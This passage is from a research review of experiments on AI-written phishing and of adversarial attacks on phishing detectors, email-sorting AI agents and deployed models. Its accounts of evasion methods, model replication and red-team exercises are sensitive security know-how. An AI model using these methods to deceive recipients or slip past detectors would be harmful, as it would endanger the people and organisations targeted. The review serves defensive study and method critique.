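The studies also used different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the strongest models available in 2024, and the GPT-4o software could keep searching until it had enough information. The Braunschweig team used much smaller models, and these used only the first five search results for each person. In a small trial with consenting volunteers, Czybik and colleagues found that ChatGPT produced better profiles than their local models. A stronger model might well have narrowed the gap with the researcher, but a trial of profiles does not show by how much.

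Sample size affects the tied result most. In a group of 25, each person accounts for four percentage points, so the true gap could still be 20 points in either direction. The gap in Braunschweig is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it depends on one researcher's writing, and another might have done better or worse.

Braunschweig is the better guide to how an organisation's own staff would respond, because the recipients were ordinary employees who had not volunteered. The 2024 experiment is better evidence of how well a strong model can research and write without help. To settle whether AI or skilled people write better phishing messages, an experiment would have to give a frontier model and several skilled people the same information about the same kind of recipients, and have them all write individual messages.

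### Phishing from a colleague's account

In lateral phishing, an attacker who has taken over one employee's account writes to that person's colleagues from a genuine internal address. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, simulated this attack at a public university with 9,129 employees, about a third of them in student jobs. The messages bypassed the university's filters.

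The team gave GPT-4 and a communications professional the same instructions for three scenarios: a supervisor asking a staff member for information about professional development, an announcement about a coming solar eclipse, and a job offer from an employee the recipient did not know. The researchers then lightly edited the professional's drafts to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and personalisation. The university recorded whether people clicked and whether they then entered data, such as a password, on the page that opened.

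| Scenario | Clicked: professional | Clicked: GPT-4 | Entered data: professional | Entered data: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All messages | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

Only the eclipse scenario shows a clear difference in clicks between the writers. Bethany and colleagues also mark the overall difference in clicks as statistically significant, but the test statistic is 1.84, below the usual threshold of 1.96. They conclude that GPT-4's messages were as effective as the professional's and sometimes more so. However, each writer produced only one email per scenario, so GPT-4's advantage in the eclipse scenario may be due to that particular email and not to GPT-4 in general. It is safer to conclude that the two writers were equally effective.

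The scenario affected clicks far more than the writer did. The supervisor's request got more than four times as many clicks as the job offer, whoever wrote it. Among the 34 people who had entered data and answered a questionnaire, trust in the internal address scored 4.77 out of 5 as a reason for believing the email, while urgency scored 3.43.

A click rate doesn't show how many people go on to enter data. In this study, 463 of the 1,052 people who clicked did so. Fewer than half of the clicks would therefore have given an attacker a password, although a real attacker might also benefit from the click itself.

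Bethany and colleagues kept personalisation roughly equal, and neither writer researched individual recipients. Their experiment is therefore a better test of writing ability than the 2024 experiment with volunteers, but it does not test whether a model can find and use personal information. The light editing made the two sets of messages more alike, which may have hidden some of the professional's strengths or weaknesses.

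Two larger studies of generic messages had similar results, although their published summaries give few figures. Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025) tested 36,699 recipients. According to Heiding and colleagues, these were employees of three organisations, and the study covered conventional phishing, phishing with QR codes and messages written by language models. Czybik and colleagues report that click rates exceeded 30 per cent, particularly in smaller companies, and that the model-written messages did better than traditional ones in some cases. Sniegowski (2025), in a master's thesis at Marquette University, tested messages from fine-tuned language models on 23,743 recipients and found that they often seemed more credible. According to Czybik and colleagues, both studies used fixed templates, so they compare ways of writing generic messages and do not test the effect of personalisation.

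The same kind of message can get a click rate of about 4 per cent at a university that has just warned its staff and over 30 per cent at a small company. A difference between an organisation's own click rate and a published one therefore mostly reflects different circumstances.

### Hoxhunt's series

Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, produced the only series that repeats a comparison over several years. Its *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) compares AI with the company's "human red teams", who in this case write messages for phishing drills and do not carry out full red team exercises. The recipients were employees of Hoxhunt's customers. The table gives click rates, which Hoxhunt calls failure rates.

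| Round | AI-written | Human-written | AI compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | 31% lower |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | about 10% lower |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | about 24% higher |

In Hoxhunt's 2023 test, people and ChatGPT each wrote a phishing message from the same single prompt, and people were better at deceiving recipients. For the later rounds, Hoxhunt built an AI agent that had access to each recipient's role, country and similar details, and kept refining the agent. It sent 70,000 messages in each of those rounds. In November 2024 the agent was better than people at deceiving new users but worse at deceiving users with more than six months of training. By March 2025 it did at least as well as people against users of every skill level.

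Hoxhunt summarises the series as a 55 per cent improvement in AI relative to people, adding the 31 per cent deficit of 2023 to the 24 per cent lead of 2025. This improvement came from the human rate, which fell by almost half between 2023 and 2025, while the AI's rate also fell slightly. The company acknowledges that the change in method makes the 2023 rates a poor baseline for 2025. The last two rounds are better evidence of progress, since the AI's rate rose by about a third in a few months while the human rate barely changed.

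Hoxhunt's 2025 result does not show that AI writes better phishing than people. The agent had two tasks, which were to write a new message and to improve one that a person had written. Hoxhunt does not report results for the two tasks separately, so some of the AI's success may rest on human work. It also does not report how many human-written messages it sent, whether it assigned recipients at random, whether the AI and human messages covered similar topics, or whether the human writers had the same details about each recipient as the agent. The company also has an interest in the result, because the page that reports it advertises the agent as part of Hoxhunt's training product.

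The low rates are less surprising given that the recipients were already on a training platform that regularly sent them simulated phishing, so they had practice at recognising it. They may also have learned to recognise Hoxhunt's own messages, which would make them look more resistant to phishing than they are.

### Ratings, intentions and willingness

Sending very personal phishing to real employees is hard to justify, particularly if it names their colleagues. Some researchers therefore show people the messages in a survey or an interview and ask what they think. This lets them compare messages more closely, but people studying a message for a researcher behave differently from people clearing their inbox, so ratings of how convincing a message seems and stated intentions to click can't be treated as click rates.

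*Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024; final version August 2026) reports a pilot study at Brigham Young University. The 25 participants supplied details about their jobs, hobbies and social media posts. Each then received 12 printed text messages based on these details, six written by GPT-4 and six by students. They ranked the messages from most to least convincing and marked the point in the ranking above which they would click. The researchers did not tell them at first that the messages were simulated phishing.

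Participants put 28 per cent of GPT-4's messages and 21 per cent of the students' messages above that point. With so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 percentage points in the students' favour to 16 in GPT-4's. The students were also a modest baseline, because they had only about 15 minutes to write up to four messages each. The topic made a clearer difference. Participants said they would click on 38 per cent of the messages about their job, 19 per cent of those about hobbies and 17 per cent of those about social media posts.

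This Brigham Young study was in the news in September 2026. Nobody in it received a live message, and Francia and colleagues write that it did not establish a difference between GPT-4's messages and the students'. The Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) nevertheless reported that AI often exceeded people in deceptiveness and that its messages "fooled people 28% of the time". The article also quotes a team member who said AI did as well as or better than people about 80% of the time. In the paper's comparison of intended clicks, GPT-4 did better for 12 of the 25 participants, the students did better for seven, and six were tied. GPT-4 therefore did at least as well as the students for 18 participants, and the students did at least as well as GPT-4 for 13.

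*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the same university, examined how much personal detail helps. The researchers recruited 180 working adults in the United States and told them they would see simulated phishing. GPT-4o wrote eight emails for each participant, two at each of four levels of detail. The lowest level used only the person's workplace. The second added their name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the highest a colleague's name and a shared project.

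Each additional level raised the average rating by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28 per cent. The odds roughly doubled over the three steps from the lowest level to the highest. Participants who would not click also became less likely to report the email and more likely to delete it. In a real organisation, deleting the email without reporting it would leave the security desk with no warning.

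The participants' explanations also suggest why more detail sometimes fails. Details that matched their role and routine made an email more believable, but they became suspicious when details were wrong or vague, or when a request would normally come through another channel. This is consistent with the Braunschweig result, in which emails to people with long profiles drifted away from the facts. The participants had supplied the details themselves, an advantage an attacker would lack. The study also included no human-written emails, so it did not test whether a person would have used the same details better.

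In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) examined details that an attacker could find without help. They collected posts from 200 public Instagram accounts and had several models write roughly 18,000 emails based on people's interests, relationships, moods and recent events. Models and human raters compared these with about 4,000 real phishing emails on eight qualities, including how personal and how believable they seemed. The AI-written emails scored better, and people found them less suspicious. Ten to 15 posts per person gave the models most of the useful information.

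The team sent none of these emails, so there is no click rate. The comparison also favoured the models, because the real emails came from a general collection of phishing and had not been written for the people in the study. It shows that personalised AI messages seem more believable than ordinary phishing, but not that AI personalises better than a person would. A typical email used only one or two of the facts the model had found about its target, and the model made up most of the other names, places and organisations. A rater may find an invented detail plausible, but the target would often know it was false.

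Other researchers test only whether a model will produce phishing material and how well it does so. Malloy and Tegawende (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, asked 40 AI coding agents to copy a website for use in phishing. None refused outright, but many failed to produce a working site. Such a test can help a developer check its safeguards, but it doesn't measure whether the page would deceive anyone.

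### Personalisation, authorship and scale

The click experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Recipients | What they had been told | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues, generic | University staff | A phishing exercise was coming | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| Czybik and colleagues, personalised | University staff with public information online | A phishing exercise was coming | 10.4% | 24.2% |
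| Heiding and colleagues | Paid volunteers | They would get marketing emails | 54% | 54%, from one shared email |
| Bethany and colleagues | University staff and student workers | Drills take place regularly | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| Hoxhunt, March 2025 | Employees of its customers | They were on a training platform | 2.78% | 2.25% |

The most consistent finding is that personalisation makes phishing more effective. It raised clicks in Braunschweig and stated intentions in the survey of 180 workers. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues also cite research from before language models, in which information from social networks raised phishing success from 16 to 72 per cent. The size of the effect is much less certain. The best estimate from Braunschweig is a factor of 1.8, but it comes from one university and partly different topics, and the benefit nearly vanished for people with long profiles.

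The Braunschweig results and the lateral phishing study both suggest that models can write a generic phishing email about as well as a skilled person. When the writer must also choose which facts about the recipient to use, the best evidence favours people, but it comes from one researcher competing with small models. The models that the researchers name all date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones were available by late 2026. None of these experiments measured clicks on messages from those newer models, so the gap between 10 and 24 per cent is not evidence of a current limit on what AI can do.

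An attacker could get more clicks by using a model than by writing emails by hand, even if each email is less effective, because the model produces them much faster. In Braunschweig, the researcher spent 11 hours and 40 minutes on 100 emails, which drew 24 clicks, or about two per hour of work. The models took about 45 seconds per email on a single graphics processor and drew about eight clicks per hour, with almost no human labour and at a cost of about three cents per email. Czybik and colleagues point out, however, that a large campaign can also leave patterns, such as repeated sender names, that defenders can use to block it.

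The added danger from personalisation depends on how many people the attacker can reach. In Braunschweig the two generic messages alone drew 144 clicks, so an attacker who needed only one click anywhere in the university would have gained little from personalising them. Personalisation would help more against a small team. If an attacker could write only to the 20 people in an accounts department, and they clicked at the same rates as the Braunschweig staff with public information, the chance of at least one click would be about 70 per cent with generic messages and 89 per cent with the model's personalised ones. This assumes that each person decides independently, but in a real office the first person to recognise the message may warn the others.

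## Tests of adversarial examples against detectors

Besides email filters, a phisher has to get past browsers and security products that check the page behind a link. Many of these detectors are also machine-learning models, and researchers have tested how easily an attacker could get an altered page, address or file past them.

Phishing and malware detectors suit such tests because the attacker creates the input that the model classifies. A phisher writes the whole page and can rewrite it at will, whereas someone trying to fool a road-sign classifier has to tamper with a sign that belongs to somebody else. The main limit is that the altered page or file must still work. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* that a phishing page has to keep both its appearance and its functions, while an adversarial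 image only has to keep its appearance and adversarial malware only its functions.

### Changing the numbers and changing the page

A detector's software converts a web page into features, which are numbers such as the length of the page's address, and the model receives only those numbers. Researchers can alter the numbers directly, or they can alter a real page and let the software recompute them. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls an attack on the numbers a feature-space attack and an attack with a real object a problem-space attack.

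Let z be a real page or program and φ(z) its features. A feature-space attack looks for a change δ such that the model misjudges φ(z) + δ. A problem-space attack needs a new object, z′, that still works and whose own features fool the model. For a given δ there may be no such object, because the conversion from objects to numbers usually has no inverse. Altering the object also tends to move features that the attacker meant to leave alone:

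φ(z′) = φ(z) + δ + side effects

Suppose a malware detector records a program's size and the number of system functions it calls. A researcher can edit these values to halve the number of calls and keep the size the same, but removing a call from the actual program may break it, and any code that replaces the call changes the size.

Feature-space results can therefore overstate the danger, since a working object with the required features may not exist. They can also understate it, because researchers often allow only small changes to the feature values, whereas a criminal can change a program as much as necessary as long as it still runs.

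Pierazzi and colleagues want designers of problem-space attacks to state which changes the attacker can make, which functions the object must keep, whether it would pass a person's inspection, and what routine processing it must survive. They found that earlier attacks on malware detectors fell short of this. For example, one made additions that a routine clean-up could remove, and another left traces that simple tools could spot. In their own test, which used about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, they produced realistic malicious apps that evaded a leading detector and a hardened version of it. Each app took a few minutes to produce on average.

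### DeepPhish

The best-known tests on phishing date from 2018 to 2023, so their success rates apply to the detectors of that time. The earliest, DeepPhish, is unusual because it compared its results with those of real criminals. The security company Cyxtera ran it in 2018 as a red team and blue team project, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepPhish Project Shows Malicious AI is Not as Dangerous as Feared*.

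The red team started from about 1.1 million confirmed phishing addresses in PhishTank, a public database. It couldn't observe criminals directly, so it inferred two groups from similarities between their attacks. It then ran each group's addresses through Cyxtera's own detector, which judged a page by its web address alone, and trained a model to generate new addresses from what had worked. Correa Bahnsen (2018), in *DeepPhish Simulating Malicious AI*, gives these results:

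| Source of the addresses | Known addresses | Criminals' addresses that evaded the detector | Model's addresses that evaded the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All phishing in the database | 1,146,441 | 0.24% | – |
| First group | 1,009 | 0.69% | 20.90% |
| Second group | 102 | 4.91% | 36.28% |

These figures are the shares of addresses that the detector missed. The team's patent, *Phishing detection enhanced through machine learning techniques* (Correa Bahnsen, Torroledo Pena and colleagues, 2021), calls this share "effectiveness" and distinguishes it from "success", the share of addresses that yield someone's credentials, which DeepPhish did not measure.

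For the first group, the model's rate was 30 times the criminals', but there are several reasons to distrust that comparison. The criminals' rates rest on about seven missed addresses in the first group and five in the second, and they are probably too low. When the detector was tested only on addresses it had not trained on, it missed about 1.1 per cent of the phishing, more than four times the 0.24 per cent it missed in the whole database. A likely explanation is that it had trained on many of the criminals' addresses, while the model's were new to it. The red team also knew which addresses this detector had missed, and the criminals may never have encountered it.

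The blue team then retrained the detector on what DeepPhish had done, and the red team's success rate fell, though SecurityWeek gives no figure. Correa Bahnsen concluded that anti-phishing technology with AI "will always come out on top", but a single round in which the defenders moved last can't support that conclusion.

### Detectors in browsers and in research

Lei and colleagues attacked Google's phishing page filter, which had billions of users and ran in both Chrome and Firefox. They tested attacks with full, partial and no knowledge of the filter's internals. Every attack succeeded, taking less than a second per page on average, and the altered pages looked and worked as before.

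Even the attacker with no inside knowledge could send unlimited queries and received a numerical score for each one. With a score, the attacker can tell whether a change helped even if the filter still blocks the page. An attacker could plausibly have this access to a filter that runs in the user's own browser, but an outsider can learn much less from a company's mail server. Lei and colleagues had also examined other detectors, but those were either not publicly accessible or gave no score. The perfect result therefore comes from the detector that was easiest to study, which may not be typical.

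One test used no score from the target detector. It ran pages altered to fool Google's filter against TrafficLight, a Bitdefender product whose design is secret. In the best result, 81.25 per cent got through, which shows that an attacker may be able to practise on one detector and then attack another.

Lei and colleagues also built a defence called Pelican, which compares a new page with phishing pages that a detector has recently caught. It recognised all 915 altered pages in their test. But they had altered those pages to fool Google's filter, so the result is weak evidence of how Pelican would perform against an attacker who expects it.

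Three years later, *Raze to the Ground* (Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) showed that 30 queries were enough to completely defeat detectors from an academic benchmark. The attacker knew nothing about a detector's internals but again saw its confidence score after each query. Earlier attacks on the same benchmark, which used no queries, had been much weaker, and some had made pages look more suspicious. Montaruli and colleagues also used a wider range of changes, so the queries may not explain all of the improvement. A limit on queries would have to be very strict to stop an attacker who needs only 30.

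### The 2021 evasion competition

In August and September 2021, Microsoft and several partners ran the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, which had a new anti-phishing track. The security company CUJO AI built seven phishing detection models of increasing difficulty solely for the contest, although Microsoft had promised "a realistic setting". CUJO AI also supplied ten phishing pages. Entrants had to alter each page so that it looked exactly the same in a browser but the model rated the probability of phishing below 10 per cent. Each of the 70 combinations of page and model was worth one point, and ties went to the entrant who had used fewer queries.

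CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) lists nine entrants. The last column below divides each entrant's queries by their evasions.

| Place | Evasions out of 70 | Queries | Queries per evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 70 | 608 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 | 143 |
| 5 | 48 | 301 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 40 | 1,113 | 28 |
| 7 | 36 | 129 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 4 | 98 | 25 |
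| 9 | 3 | 110,222 | 36,741 |

Everyone had the same targets and the same access, so the table mostly shows differences in skill and effort. The entrant who sent by far the most queries managed only three evasions. Three outside teams achieved a perfect score with a few hundred queries, while CUJO AI's own testers needed about 5,000 despite knowing something about the system's internals. The winners worked at Kaspersky, a security company. The nine entrants together evaded the models in 65 per cent of combinations, but almost none of them had an individual success rate close to that, so a single rate for "an attacker" would hide these differences.

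Malware detectors did better in the same competition. According to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021), no entrant got a perfect score against them, and the best detectors missed less than 0.2 per cent of almost 90,000 submissions. But that figure counts every failed attempt, and an attacker can keep trying with the same file. The winning team evaded the detectors 196 times with 600 queries. It had also entered a detector in the contest for defenders, and CUJO AI thinks knowing that detector gave the team a slight edge.

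The 2022 competition did not limit queries or count them in the scoring. Its anti-phishing track received 78,214 queries, and CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports that the winner didn't send the most. *Evading Anti-Phishing Models*, by Gao, Ampel and Samtani, is a field note on their entry.

Developers have since started testing new detectors against published attacks. *PhishLang* (2024) reports tests of a detector against the attacks from *Raze to the Ground*. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) reports tests of another on altered pages from SpacePhish, the benchmark that Montaruli and colleagues had attacked. The detector's performance fell measurably on one of two collections, but its developers judged it robust overall. They credit its reliance on page structure, which is hard to change without spoiling how the page looks or works. Standard sets of altered pages make detectors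 easier to compare, but an attacker who could query a new detector might find other changes that evade it.

### Getting past the reader

All of these tests measure only whether a detector made a mistake, but a change that fools the detector may make the reader suspicious.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested adversarial phishing pages on 470 people in the United States. They built a detector that caught 98 per cent of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of legitimate ones. They then altered phishing pages in four ways and kept examples that evaded the detector. Each participant judged screenshots of 15 pages that carried the names of well-known brands. Half of the participants saw ordinary phishing pages among the legitimate ones, and the other half saw altered phishing pages instead.

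| Type of phishing page | Share of judgments that correctly called it phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Altered by adding typos | 85% |
| Altered in one of three other ways | 50–56% |
| Made by real attackers, and missed by a commercial detector | 63% |

People recognised 62 per cent of the evasive pages, but the typos account for much of the difference between that rate and the rate for ordinary phishing pages. The other three laboratory alterations made no statistically significant difference. Participants seldom noticed them, and even those who correctly called the page phishing usually gave an unrelated reason. Text mattered most to people who thought a page was phishing, and 42 per cent of their comments about text mentioned typos.

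Yuan and colleagues told participants that the study was about detecting phishing, so people at home or at work would probably recognise fewer phishing pages. The study still supports their main criticism of earlier research, that a test should compare altered pages with ordinary ones on people as well as on the detector.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of when a noticeable alteration helps an attacker. The estimate multiplies the share of pages that get past the detector by the share of readers those pages deceive. The detector lets through 2 per cent of ordinary phishing pages, which deceive 49 per cent of readers, so about 1 per cent pass and deceive. Pages with typos deceive only 15 per cent of readers, but they would match that 1 per cent if about one in 15 got past the detector. If a weak detector let through half of ordinary phishing pages, about 25 per cent would pass and deceive,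 so adding typos would lower the attacker's success rate even if every altered page got through. This estimate assumes that the few ordinary pages the detector misses are as convincing as the rest. Even so, it suggests that a clumsy alteration can help against a strong detector, and that an attacker facing a weak one may do better without it.

### What evasion costs

Alterations also differ in how much time and money they take. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, tried to measure this with a public collection of 11,055 websites. The collection describes each site by thirty features, each marked as suspicious, neutral or legitimate. Four common types of model classified between 93 and 97 per cent of the sites correctly in an ordinary test.

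Allagan and colleagues then scored every change to a feature by the effort it takes. A change that a phisher can make within a day scores one unit, and one that takes weeks, such as building up a site's traffic, scores four. For each phishing site that a model had detected, they calculated the minimal evasion cost, which is the lowest total score of any set of changes that would make the model accept the site.

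In a sample of 300 sites that all four models had detected, the median minimal evasion cost was 2 for each model. More than 80 per cent of the changes involved three low-cost features. A high score in an ordinary test therefore did not indicate a high evasion cost.

A short argument explains the similarity between the models. Let c be the lowest cost of any single change, and let α be the share of caught sites that could evade the model with one change at that cost. Then at least a share α of those sites have a minimal evasion cost no higher than c. If α is at least one half, the median cost can't exceed c either. This follows almost directly from the definitions, so how much it explains depends on how large α is in practice. With all 30 features, 31 per cent of sites could evade detection with one change at the lowest cost.

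On this view, a defender gains little from a more sophisticated model that relies on the same easily faked features, and should choose features that are hard to fake. Removing only some of the easily faked features may not help. One reduced set consisted mostly of hard-to-fake features but kept one that was easy to fake, and the median cost of evasion stayed at 2. When Allagan and colleagues also ruled out the slowest changes, some models that used mostly hard-to-fake features became impossible to evade for 17 to 19 per cent of sites, but the median for the remaining sites didn't change.

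These results are in feature space and have the weaknesses that Pierazzi and colleagues describe. Nobody built the altered sites or checked that they would still work, and a real change might affect other features. The prices are also estimates. Scaling them all equally would not change the pattern, but ranking the features differently by price could. The four models shared one set of 30 features, so the results don't rule out that a model that reads the whole page would be harder to evade.

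*A Lightweight Hybrid MLP-Based Framework for Real-Time Phishing URL Detection* (2026) reports a result that seems much more reassuring. When its developers altered a sample of 5,000 legitimate and phishing addresses, detection stayed at about 98.7 per cent or higher. The two results are compatible because the developers applied a fixed list of manipulations, whereas Allagan and colleagues searched for the easiest change that would work on each site. A detector can withstand every manipulation on a list and still fail against an attacker who looks for its particular weakness. The developers also warn that real campaigns may be more sophisticated.

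### Would an attacker find the weakness, or need it?

A successful laboratory test proves that a weakness exists, which is enough reason for a developer to work on it. But a criminal would need similar access to find the same weakness, and most of the tests above gave the attacker either a score after every query or a calculation of the best possible change. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) assumes an attacker closer to an ordinary phisher, who can reword an email but can't see the model's internals or confidence scores. The study mainly measures how much less accurate the detector is on altered emails than on normal ones, which doesn't show how likely anyone is to alter emails that effectively.

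The time an attack takes to prepare also matters. Allagan and colleagues cite research in which the median phishing campaign lasted less than 21 hours, so an attack that takes weeks to prepare is of little use for a page that will soon disappear. But a criminal who already had a tool as fast as the one Lei and colleagues built could alter each new page in a second. The hard part would be developing the tool and getting access to a suitable detector to practise on.

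A criminal who could find a detector's weakness may not need to exploit it. If the detector misses 2 per cent of ordinary phishing pages, 200 of every 10,000 get through unaltered, which may be enough for a gang that depends on volume. An attacker who wants to reach a few particular people behind a good filter has much more reason to study the filter.

Language models have made some evasion possible without such study. In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rephrase phishing emails from two public collections to get them past detectors. They tested the results on Gmail's spam filter, SpamAssassin, Proofpoint, three older types of machine-learning model and five language models. All detected the rephrased emails less well than the originals. The attacker needed no scores and no knowledge of any filter's internals. However, the originals were old-fashioned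 scams that filters recognised easily, so part of the drop may reflect how crude they were. Afane and colleagues measured only detection, so the rephrased emails may have been more or less convincing to people than the originals.

### AI agents that judge email

Some AI agents now sort a user's email and act on it without asking, so a phishing message may only need to deceive the agent.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested how well language models detect phishing. For each email, a model acting as an agent had to decide whether to proceed with the link or block it. Eleven models each judged 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, under ten configurations, for a total of 220,000 judgments. Each configuration was a set of standing instructions that an operator gives the agent.

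The configuration often mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1 per cent of the phishing in one configuration and 97 per cent in another. Across the six basic configurations, the average share let through by the 11 models ranged from 7 to 55 per cent. The configuration that let through the least was hardly usable because it blocked 57 per cent of legitimate emails. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since an agent that blocks every email would catch all phishing.

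Litvak then tuned the configurations. In the best one for GPT-4o-mini, the model caught 93.7 per cent of the phishing and blocked only 3.8 per cent of the legitimate emails. But 73 of the phishing emails happened to satisfy the main check this configuration relied on, and the model caught only 30.1 per cent of those. Under the plainest configuration, the 11 models on average caught more of these 73 emails (81.2 per cent) than of the other phishing (54.9 per cent), so the tuning had created the weakness. These 73 emails are the closest thing in the benchmark to adversarial examples, and an attacker could produce similar ones without querying the agent, by guessing what it checks.

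The low false-alarm rate was fragile too. Litvak tested two models on 100 more legitimate emails, of a kind common in offices but rare in the benchmark, and the tuned agents blocked 72 and 89 per cent of them. An organisation that relied on the benchmark's figure could find its agent blocking much of its ordinary email.

Litvak also argues that better instructions alone can't solve the problem, and that agents need outside information, such as the age of a web domain. The evidence for a firm limit is thin because it comes from re-testing three models on ten emails that all three had already missed, so a high failure rate was almost guaranteed. The exact rates are also a poor guide to newer agents, since the models all date from 2025 or earlier and Litvak left out the most capable versions as too slow and expensive for sorting email. Still, the wide variation within a single model is a good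 reason for a red team to test an agent exactly as the organisation has configured it, and to include a sample of the organisation's own legitimate mail.

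## Reports of exercises on AI systems in use

In most laboratory tests, researchers start with direct access to the model. A red team attacking a working system first has to find and reach the model, and also has to deal with the software and people around it. Few teams publish accounts of these exercises. Three of the earliest public accounts describe exercises that MITRE dates to 2020. Microsoft attacked an internal service of Azure, its cloud computing business, and a new product for running AI on or near the devices that collect the data ("at the edge"). MITRE attacked a commercial service that identifies people by their faces.

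The table below draws on the summaries in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue's July release.

| | Azure service | Edge product | Face identification service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Disrupt the service | Make an image model misclassify | Make the service give a particular wrong answer |
| Starting access | A valid account | A public version of the underlying model | A valid account |
| Ordinary intrusion | Research on the target, entry to the network, theft of the model and its data | Research on the target | Research on the target, use of the account |
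| Attack on the model | Adversarial examples prepared offline, then used on the live service | Automated changes to an image, too small for people to notice | A printed pattern, designed on a substitute model |
| Outcome | Goal achieved | Goal achieved | Goal achieved |
| Not published | Attempts, scale of the disruption, whether defenders noticed | Product name, attempts, practical consequences | Service name, attempts, success rate |

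### The Azure service

The Azure exercise combined ordinary intrusion with an attack on a model more fully than the other two. MITRE does not describe what the service did, but Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* describes what appears to be the same exercise at greater length, based on a conference talk by Hyrum Anderson of Microsoft. The target was a web portal for requesting computing resources, and a model decided which physical machine would handle each request.

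The red team began with working login details, assuming that a real attacker could get some through phishing or a reused password. It then found that anyone could read the model's training data and key parts of the process that collected the data. The team used these to build a rough replica of the model, and used the replica to look for requests that the real model would allocate badly. It then logged in through a different account and made such requests, causing a denial of service in which other programs on the same machine could not get the resources they needed.

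The two accounts differ on how much access the attack required. According to MITRE, the team found and copied the model file, which would amount to white-box access. Anderson described a replica built from the training data and said it was probably not identical to the real model. Restricting access to the model file would have stopped the attack MITRE describes, but perhaps not the one Anderson described.

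Anderson also explained that the team practised offline because it did not know what monitoring the live service had, and testing ideas there might have given the attack away. Laboratory tests with unlimited queries leave out this realistic constraint. It is unclear from either account whether Microsoft's defenders noticed anything during the final attack.

The exercise shows how much an attacker could do with a single stolen password, though it did not test the phishing step. Anderson concluded that companies should not consider internal models safe just because outsiders can't reach them directly. He recommended protecting the data and the model, and adding simple checks on the model's decisions, such as a rule against overloading a machine. Such a check limits the damage even when an attacker has fooled the model.

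### The edge product and the face identification service

The edge exercise was much closer to a laboratory test. The original *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the forerunner of ATLAS, lists research on the target as the team's only ordinary intrusion technique. The exercise succeeded when the model misclassified an image, but the public summary does not connect that mistake to any harm. A wrong label might stop a production line or have no effect, depending on how a customer uses the product.

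Microsoft had built the product on a publicly available model, so the team could study that model first. Many companies adapt public models because training one from scratch is expensive. An attacker who identifies the original model can practise on it without breaking into anything.

MITRE's team wanted the face identification service to give a particular wrong answer, which is harder than causing any error at all. It used its account to find out which people the service could recognise, then developed the printed pattern on its own model.

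MITRE originally described the last step as including the pattern in the "input stream" through the service's programming interface, but its current entry describes the team placing the printed pattern in the physical environment. Both descriptions would be true if the team took its own photographs of the printed pattern and submitted them. That would be easier than fooling a fixed camera at a guarded entrance, where the attacker can't control the lighting or the angle and a guard may ask about the strange pattern. The exercise is therefore good evidence that a printed pattern can fool a commercial service, but weaker evidence that an intruder could use one to get through a door.

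### How the cases were chosen

The catalogue cites no fuller report of any of the three exercises. The original page gives their source as "None", and MITRE's current entries still have empty reference lists. For the Azure exercise there is also Anderson's talk, and Dark Reading mentions a Microsoft page on GitHub with more information. All these accounts rely on what the organisations that carried out the attacks chose to disclose, so outsiders have little independent evidence to check them against.

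The way the catalogue selects cases also favours successful attacks. In 2020, Microsoft described the first collection as a curated set of vulnerabilities and attacker behaviours that it and MITRE had vetted as effective against working systems. The original page's call for contributions was for attacks that had exploited a vulnerability in a commercial system in production and that contributors had permission to share. This left out failed attacks, and might also have left out successful ones that teams were not allowed to share. The success rate among published cases would therefore be close to 100 per cent even if most attacks failed.

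Commercial interests also affect the selection. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* describes a case from iProov's internal red team. iProov presented MITRE's acceptance of the case as recognition that remote identity checks face risks beyond the classic attacks. The ten highest-numbered cases in the July 2026 release are all exercises, and most come from companies that sell security products or services. Their findings can still be sound, but these companies have a reason to look for weaknesses that their customers will pay to fix.

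MITRE labels a case involving the facial recognition company Clearview AI an incident rather than an exercise, although the person who got into the company's code was a security researcher. According to the original page, the case also involved no adversarial machine learning. Counting the entries labelled "Incident" would therefore overstate the number of malicious attacks on models.

A self-selected collection can still disprove a claim that something is impossible. Two of MITRE's cases do this for email:

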